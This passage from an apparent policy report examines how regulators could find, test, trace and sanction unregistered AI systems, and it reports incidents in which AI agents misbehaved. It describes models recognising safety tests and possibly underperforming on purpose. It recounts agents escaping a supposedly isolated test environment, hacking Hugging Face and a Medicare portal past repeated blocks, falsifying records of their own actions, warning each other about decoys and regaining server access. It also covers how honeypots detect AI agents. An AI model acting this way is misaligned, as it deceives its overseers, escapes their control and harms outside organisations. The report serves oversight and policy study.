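A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Testers have reason to doubt a reassuring result if the model recognised the test, although recognition doesn't prove that it performed worse. Testers who have the weights can read the model's written reasoning and briefly train the model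 on the task. If the model's score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already.

Finally, a system can improve after the test even if nobody retrains it. Its operator might write a better harness, connect new tools or let it work longer on each problem. A regulator therefore can't rely indefinitely on a test that found the system harmless.

Scores can also be too high if the questions and answers were in a model's training data, so a government needs tests that it keeps private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning that their scores improve more than the underlying skill does.

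### How likely is testing to catch a dangerous system?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of this problem. They place systems and tests on a single scale of danger, and use four quantities:

- *y* is the system's true level of danger, which the testers don't know.
- *y** is the threshold that matters to the regulator.
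- *ŷ* is the highest level of danger that the tests detect.
- *r* is the sensitivity of the tests at a given level. It is higher where there are more tests or better ones.

Tests for dangers above the system's true level always come back negative. If the system has crossed the threshold, the chance that the tests miss this is

P(miss) = exp(−∫ *r*(u) du), with the integral running from *y** to *y*.

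The integral adds up all the useful testing between the threshold and the system's true level. If the sensitivity is constant over that range, the formula becomes

P(miss) = exp(−*r* × (*y* − *y**)).

Suppose the threshold is 5, the system's true level is 10 and the sensitivity is 0.5. The chance of a miss is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If the true level is 6, just above the threshold, the chance rises to exp(−0.5 × 1), or about 61%. The table also includes a more sensitive set of tests and a case where the testers have no good tests above level 6.

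| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing a system at level 6 | Chance of missing a system at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 61% | 8% |
| 2 throughout | 14% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 61% | 41% |

The last row is the most worrying because the most dangerous systems need the hardest tests, and those are the most difficult to write. Without good tests above level 6, the regulator misses a level 10 system about five times as often.

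Tests below the threshold don't affect these results. A regulator that has found one system and wants to know whether it is above the threshold should therefore concentrate on tests above the threshold. Bova and colleagues warn against doing only this when tracking the whole industry, because the regulator would miss systems approaching the threshold. They recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current best estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

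In the model, if sensitivity *r* is constant and the system is well up the scale, the highest level detected is on average about 1 ÷ *r* levels below the true level. At a sensitivity of 0.5, that is two levels. If new systems become one level more dangerous each period, testers with this sensitivity who detect the crossing will do so about one and a half periods late. At a sensitivity of 2, the delay is half a period.

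These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations and concluded that their sensitivity would be hard to work out. The model also assumes that tests never raise false alarms, and that a single scale can rank dangers in fields as different as hacking and biology.

Deliberate underperformance by a model would do more damage than a few missing tests, because it could lower the sensitivity at every level at once. If it cut the sensitivity from 2 to 0.2, the chance of missing a system at level 10 would rise from almost nothing to exp(−1), or 37%. The testers would have run the same tests and would probably feel just as confident.

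### What governments have found by testing other people's models

The American and British governments have tested several Chinese open-weight models without relying on the developers' own results. These tests are the closest examples of what a regulator would have to do with a newly found system, but the testers knew who had made the models, and the developers had published recommended settings. A regulator might not have this information about an unregistered system.

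CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from five fields. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the results. The model appeared to be about two months behind the leading American models on DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

The private tests help explain the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public tests, or chosen to report the tests on which its model did well. Either way, a regulator that relied on the developer's figures would have overestimated the model's ability.

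CAISI combined the benchmarks by putting models and tasks on a single scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. On that scale, a lead of about 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 7% of the time.

CAISI then tested GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it performed about as well as a model only four months older, Claude Opus 4.6 from the American company Anthropic. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place, which may have lowered some scores. But GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-writing tasks in a separate check,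 so refusals probably had little effect on its cyber results.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, while the hardest eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

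The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the range, GLM-5.2 matched a model from just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than one that was seven months older and had not been a leader in cyber. UK AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

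AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. When a model stalls halfway through an attack, testers can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The range has no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI's testers made no special effort at elicitation and think they slightly underestimated the models. ARC Prize's results with Astra suggest the underestimate may be larger than they think.

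These tests were cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but this didn't stop the testers, who could usually get it to comply within a few more attempts.

UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a small selection of tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

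Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The model did not reach the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in about 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

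That one success shows why the number of attempts matters. An attacker who can keep trying cares much more about the best attempt than about the average. If a model's true success rate is 10%, a tester who makes three attempts has a 73% chance of seeing only failures (0.9^3), and needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

| Testers | Model | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
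| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, including two on cyber | Like a model six months older overall, four months older on cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Four to seven months behind on cyber |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | One exploit benchmark and one simulated attack | Better than GLM-5.2, far below the American leaders |

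Small differences between such results mean little, since the same model's score can vary between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment.

A regulator needs to keep a testing team ready and be willing to act on the team's findings. In an article for Just Security, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department officials hesitated. CAISI may now be in a worse position. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre has stopped publishing assessments and has no permanent leader, though this is a news aggregator's summary and so a fairly weak source.

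### Working out which model it came from

Testers can save a lot of work if they know which model the system was built on. A provenance test, which checks whether one model derives from another, is likely to be useful because many companies start from somebody else's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

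If testers have the weights of both models, they can compare them layer by layer to check whether one is descended from the other. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a descendant will usually resemble its ancestor far more closely than an unrelated model does. A developer could try to hide the connection by rearranging parts of the network without affecting what it does, so the comparison has to allow for reordered parts.

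Testers who have only a public interface have to compare answers. They send the same prompts to the unknown system and to models it may have been built from, and count how often it chooses the same next word as each of them. They also need a baseline from unrelated models, which will often agree because many learned from the same web pages.

Suppose unrelated models agree with a possible ancestor on 40% of 200 prompts, and the unknown system agrees with it on 60%. If each prompt is an independent trial, the standard deviation, a measure of chance variation, is

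√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The result is nearly six standard deviations above the baseline, which would be very unlikely by chance. But some unrelated models agree more than others, so testers should compare the result with the full spread of agreement among unrelated models, not just the average.

Developers can make the test easier by planting a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. For example, they might train it to give a strange fixed answer to a secret prompt. If the unknown system gives the same answer to that prompt, the developer can recognise its own model. But further training may erase the fingerprint, and this method can't identify models whose developers never planted one.

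False matches become a problem when there are many possible ancestors. Suppose, using invented rates, that a test recognises 90% of true descendants and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs. If testers compare one system with 500 possible ancestors, they should expect about five false matches, and they have a 90% chance of finding the true ancestor if it is on the list. The matches form a useful shortlist, and comparing the weights could then confirm or rule out each one. If the test finds no match, the system may still come from a private model that the testers don't have.

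Distillation leaves weaker traces than fine-tuning. The student model has its own weights, so comparing them with the teacher's reveals nothing, and testers have to look for similarities between the two models' answers. Some models claim to be another company's chatbot, but this is poor evidence of distillation because they could have learned it from the many chatbot conversations on the web.

Once testers know which model a system was built from, they can start from what others have already learned about that model. If the thirty-person company's model were a version of GLM-5.2, they would know from the British and American tests that it could probably get about a third of the way through a simulated attack on a company network. Fine-tuning can damage some abilities, but the company could go back to the original weights, so the original model's results are a reasonable lower bound on what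 the company can do.

The ancestor also helps testers estimate the most the system could do, though less reliably. If records show that the company added only a little compute, a large jump in general ability is unlikely. But the company could still have greatly improved one narrow skill or removed the model's refusals. If testers have the training data, they can concentrate on the skills it covers.

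A teacher model is a less reliable guide to a system's abilities than an ancestor because a student can miss whole areas of its teacher's ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. The teacher's answers may have included very few advanced attacks. But this is a guess about one model. A student could also overtake its teacher in some areas with further training.

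### When full testing is impossible

If the regulator can't run the model, it may still know roughly how much compute the company used to train it. The thirty-person company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To compare its model with models from two years earlier, the regulator has to adjust for better training methods. If methods improve threefold a year, which is the usual estimate, the run is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP using the earlier methods. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it is equivalent to 2 × 10^27. The two results differ by a factor of about 11, and an unusually skilled or careless team could fall outside that range.

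The estimate also assumes that the company didn't start from an open-weight model. A small training run is therefore poor evidence that a system is harmless, unless the regulator has good reason to believe that the system wasn't built from an existing model or trained on another model's outputs. A large run is better evidence that a system deserves attention, so compute can help the regulator decide which system to test first. But it can't show whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

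Benchmark scores are better evidence because they measure the model itself, but a regulator has to choose the benchmarks carefully. CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 97.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of school mathematics competition problems that had become too easy to separate the two models. On the private PortBench test, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

A regulator with only a day of access should run a few difficult tasks that the model is unlikely to have seen. CAISI's method lets testers place a model on its scale using a small number of tasks, if they already know how hard those tasks are. CAISI ran only some of a set of hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 and used the method to estimate a score of 32% on the full set. Running fewer tasks widens the margin of error, as it did for Kimi K3.

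General scores may still miss a specific danger. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models on cyber tasks than overall, so a regulator relying on its overall score would have underestimated how useful it was for hacking. The regulator would not learn much about its ability in chemistry from either score.

Public rankings are the easiest scores to find, but their methods can change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index's method and added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. A regulator that finds an old score in a company's files should compare it only with scores from the same version of the index.

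## Would the system's own actions reveal it?

A regulator might first learn of an unregistered system when the system breaks into computers, helps commit fraud or produces unexplained network traffic. Somebody would first have to notice the event, recognise that an AI system caused it and work out who developed the system.

Two incidents in 2026 show how long this can take. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not notice until OpenAI told it 84 days later. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and nine days passed before anyone identified OpenAI as the developer.

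### Nine days at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, looking for material about their own test. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise, and several warnings together revealed the attack. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, says the detection happened "earlier this week", so Hugging Face detected the break-in two to five days after it began.

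The company also recognised that the attacker was an AI system, after recording more than 17,000 events across many short-lived machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. If that is right, investigators have to recognise an AI attacker mainly by its pace and persistence. They could mistake a slow AI agent for a person, or a fast conventional program for an AI agent.

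Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one with no safeguards. But most of the activity came from a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. The attack therefore drew public attention to an unreleased model, though its developer was already one of the best known in the world.

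OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later its monitoring software flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, but nobody yet linked this to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail.

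Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. They might have traced the attack to OpenAI without OpenAI's help, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a hacking test, but they decided it could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server and took it offline. Hacking tests resumed two days later. A regulator watching from outside would have seen none of these signs, because they were all on OpenAI's own network.

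### What the developer's logs added

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions from logs it had left on a code-running service, according to the company's account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The earliest action dated from 9 July, so identification took 11 days rather than nine. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test.

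In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reached a somewhat different conclusion. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

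Outside evidence was enough to show what had happened to Hugging Face's systems, but investigators needed the developer's logs to count the agents and work out why they had attacked.

Even those logs were imperfect. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale, and some communications were missing. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents and, according to The Decoder, thinks a full one could take weeks or months.

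### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

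Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent was blocked repeatedly before it found a way around the blocks, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would ask why the government's systems had missed it. The portal was an old system holding aggregate statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so it may have been less closely watched than systems with patients' files.

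OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of old agent runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first and that this had been a mistake.

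The government's handling added to the delay. OpenAI's email went to a public address for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it tended to attract hoaxes. They opened the email after almost 36 hours and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body with the most obvious interest in a misbehaving AI system, heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

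| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim notices | 13–16 July | Never, until the developer's email |
| Somebody recognises an AI system as the cause | By 16 July, Hugging Face | By 12 August, OpenAI |
| Somebody identifies the developer | 20 July, OpenAI with Hugging Face | By 12 August, OpenAI |
| Victim learns who did it | 20 July, day 9 | 10 September, day 84 |

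Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He had some reason to present OpenAI's disclosure as useful, but nothing in the government's account contradicts him.

Better monitoring by the developer greatly shortened the delay. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

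OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but the published total doesn't show how many of them had already noticed. That number would give a regulator the best available measure of how often victims detect an AI intrusion.

### If nobody knows the developer

In both cases the developer was known, kept logs and eventually came forward. Tracing a similar attack to the thirty-person company should be harder, but no measured case shows how much harder. Hugging Face could have noticed such an attack just as quickly, because detection depended on its own monitoring, but it would not have received a call from a developer that had found the stolen passwords.

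Investigators would still have leads, because an agent working over the internet uses machines and accounts that belong to somebody. A court can order a hosting company to say who paid for them. In the Hugging Face case, useful evidence turned up on other companies' services as well as the victim's. Investigators could also compare any text the agent left behind with the output of known models. But stolen accounts can point to innocent people, and a hosting company in another country may not cooperate.

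An AI attack is also weak evidence that an unregistered developer exists. Criminals can use a commercial chatbot or a downloaded model, and Hugging Face first assumed they had done so. Fraud is even harder to interpret, because a convincing false invoice could come from a person, a chatbot or both, and the victim usually sees only the invoice.

Repeated incidents would improve the odds. Suppose victims notice half of all intrusions, recognise an AI system in half of those and can trace a third of the ones they recognise. These rates are invented. A single intrusion then has a 1 in 12 chance of exposing the developer. Over ten intrusions the chance is

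1 − (11/12)^10 ≈ 58%,

and over 100 it is more than 99.9%. The real chance would be lower, because a developer that hides its accounts well once will probably do so every time. Still, an unregistered system that behaved as badly as OpenAI's agents would probably attract attention sooner or later. A system that stayed on an internal network, or whose owner used it for one carefully planned crime, might never do so.

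### Who has to report an incident

Incident-reporting laws would have sped up these cases less than one might expect. New York will allow 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, and California allows 15 days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines generally run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so OpenAI's first 55 days in the Medicare case would not have counted.

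The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified in either American state, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. The falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face case come closer to the exception for models that deceive their developer, but lawyers could dispute whether they materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Australia is considering a mandatory scheme, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome. For now, OpenAI relies on a voluntary framework that it published on 16 September with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts incidents that affect outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track" and can delay publishing them for security reasons.

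Requiring developers to report incidents does little to expose one that is avoiding the regulator, since a report would also reveal its failure to register. Some developers might not know about their own incidents, because finding them can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 dedicated chips, more chips than the thirty-person company owns. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back only to November 2025.

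Requiring victims to report attacks is more promising because the duty applies whoever the attacker is. The EU's NIS2 Directive, for example, requires many large companies and public bodies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident. These warnings go to cybersecurity authorities, and Hugging Face went to the police. An AI regulator will therefore see such reports only if the police and cybersecurity authorities pass them on, and to do that they need to know which details suggest an AI system.

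The regulator also needs people to read the reports. The European unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Having a capable model ready for the analysis would also help. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

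### Decoys that attract AI attackers

Security researchers set up decoy computers, known as honeypots, that look vulnerable and record everything an intruder does. A regulator could use them to detect intrusions without waiting for a real victim. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a honeypot, so almost every visit is worth examining.

Most visitors to a honeypot are simple programs that try common passwords on every address they can find. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), a study for Palisade Research, added two tests to pick out agents driven by language models. The decoy displays an unexpected instruction, which a language model may follow but an ordinary program will ignore. A person could follow it too, so the researchers also timed the reply, because a model usually answers much faster than a person can type.

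In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one per million attempts. The researchers did not confirm who ran the eight. The result is old for this field, so it is weak evidence of how many agents are attacking computers in late 2026. The count may also miss the most capable agents, because a careful one could ignore the planted instruction or wait before replying.

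Ordinary decoys would probably not have caught the agents in either 2026 case, because those agents chose targets that seemed likely to hold the information they needed, rather than attacking any machine with a weak password. A decoy would have to look like a source of test material or health statistics to attract them. Planting false passwords that raise an alarm when someone tries them might work better, since the Hugging Face attackers used real passwords that people had accidentally left online.

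Cooperating agents could also warn each other about a decoy. Wijk and colleagues describe agents steering newcomers away from information that they thought would disqualify them from the test.

A decoy is most useful for noticing an attack and recognising that an AI system is carrying it out. It may record the address of a rented machine and samples of the agent's text, but investigators still have to find the developer.

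### Labels for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information about the system that others can look up. After an incident, an investigator could use the identifier to find whom to contact. In practice, an operator could sign the system's web requests with a secret key and publish a matching key, so that websites could check where a request came from.

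If the Medicare agent's requests had carried a label naming OpenAI, Services Australia could have identified the company by checking its own records. The label would need to come from equipment the agent couldn't bypass. The Hugging Face agents got around OpenAI's network controls, so they might have got around a labelling system too.

An unregistered developer would leave the label off its agents. Labels could still narrow the search, because investigators could set aside traffic from agents whose operators they know. Websites could refuse unlabelled agents, but an agent can imitate a person's browser. Websites could then ask every visitor for identification, but most people would object to identifying themselves on every site they visit. No regulator has tested how much labelling would narrow a real search.

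### Software with no operator

An agent that has outlasted its operator might also copy itself to new machines. Investigators could then identify the model but find nobody to question.

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, breaks a model's ability to replicate itself into four parts: getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of its weights, setting up the copy on new machines, and keeping it running. It tests these skills separately with 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine groups. The models could rent machines and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

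The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete all four parts in sequence without anyone stopping it. If it had a 60% chance of completing each part, independently of the others, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4).

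The July incident provides later evidence about one of these parts, keeping access. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created on an internal server. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys left behind by the earlier activity and used them to regain control of the server. Agents in 2026 could therefore keep or recover access without a person's help, which the institute's tests had found difficult for models a year earlier. But this was not self-replication, since the models ran on OpenAI's own machines and the company could stop them by shutting down its workloads.

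A model that did copy itself would need somewhere to run. At about a terabyte, a copy of one of the largest open-weight models would need at least 13 H100s, or in practice two servers with eight each. OpenAI's review costs more than $500,000 a day for about 7,000 chips, which works out at about $3 per chip-hour. At that price each copy would cost

16 chips × 24 hours × $3 ≈ $1,150 a day.

The software would have to earn that money or steal the computing power. If it paid, a cloud company could examine its account and trace the payment. If it stole, the owner of the machines could notice the missing capacity or a higher bill. A hundred copies would cost about $115,000 a day and leave many more traces. But smaller or compressed models need far fewer chips, and a single copy of one could be much harder to spot among ordinary customers.

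## What can a regulator do once it has found one?

A regulator that has found an unregistered system can question its developer, test the model, order changes, impose a fine, or cut the system off from its customers and machines. Most of these powers work only if the regulator can identify and locate the developer.

The EU has the broadest set of powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models (Article 91), test them (Article 92), order them to be fixed or withdrawn (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office.

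### Demanding documents and access

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It doesn't have to show that the provider has done anything wrong. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

But the request must go to the "provider" of a general-purpose model. If the thirty-person company were in Munich, its lawyers could argue that it isn't a provider because it has never released its model. The dispute over internal models therefore affects the Commission's powers as well as the company's duty to notify. An insider's evidence that employees use the model for ordinary work would strengthen the Commission's case.

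If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The Commission adopted detailed rules for these tests on 20 July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Testers can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it and every level of access the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers tried.

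In theory, this gives testers most of what they need, including the developer's harness. It would not recover logs the developer had already deleted.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining these powers. It probably sent them on 24 August and announced them on 1 September. Mätzler gives the 24 August date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September. Mätzler is the most likely of the three to have seen a request, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

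One set of requests, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's hacking incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

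Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, so the outcome could also indicate how the Commission would treat the thirty-person company.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. This is the closest the EU has come to China's searches for missing filings. The duty to publish a summary covers general-purpose models far below the notification threshold, so a missing summary is more informative than a missing notification. Some of these companies may have a lawful excuse, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. And the AI Office can notice a missing summary only if it already knows the model exists.

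The unit of the European Commission's AI Office that evaluates advanced models has few people for this work. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, reports that the unit has about 35 of the office's roughly 145 staff, close to Stan's count of 36, and that the work will probably require more than 150 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety.

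Even if all 38 people the office was adding that summer joined the unit, it would have about half the staff it needs by Dagens PS's estimate. The EU's rigid pay scales slow recruitment. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Someone still has to read the answers from more than 30 companies, though, which leaves little time to look for unknown developers.

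### Ordering a fix or a withdrawal

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It must show that the other measures are necessary and appropriate. It can fine a provider that refuses, but the article gives it no way to remove the model.

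A withdrawal order would do little to the thirty-person company, which has never put its model on the market and could keep using it internally. The Commission would have to rely on its power to require the company to reduce risk, and so would need to test the model first.

In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A company might challenge this power in court because it appears in the procedural rules and not in Article 93.

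### Fines in Europe and America

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model can also lead to a fine. A company that never calculated its compute would look negligent, while one with a careful legal opinion that the Act doesn't cover internal models would have a better defence.

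The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years start only when the breach ends, so a developer can't escape a fine by keeping an undeclared model secret for five years.

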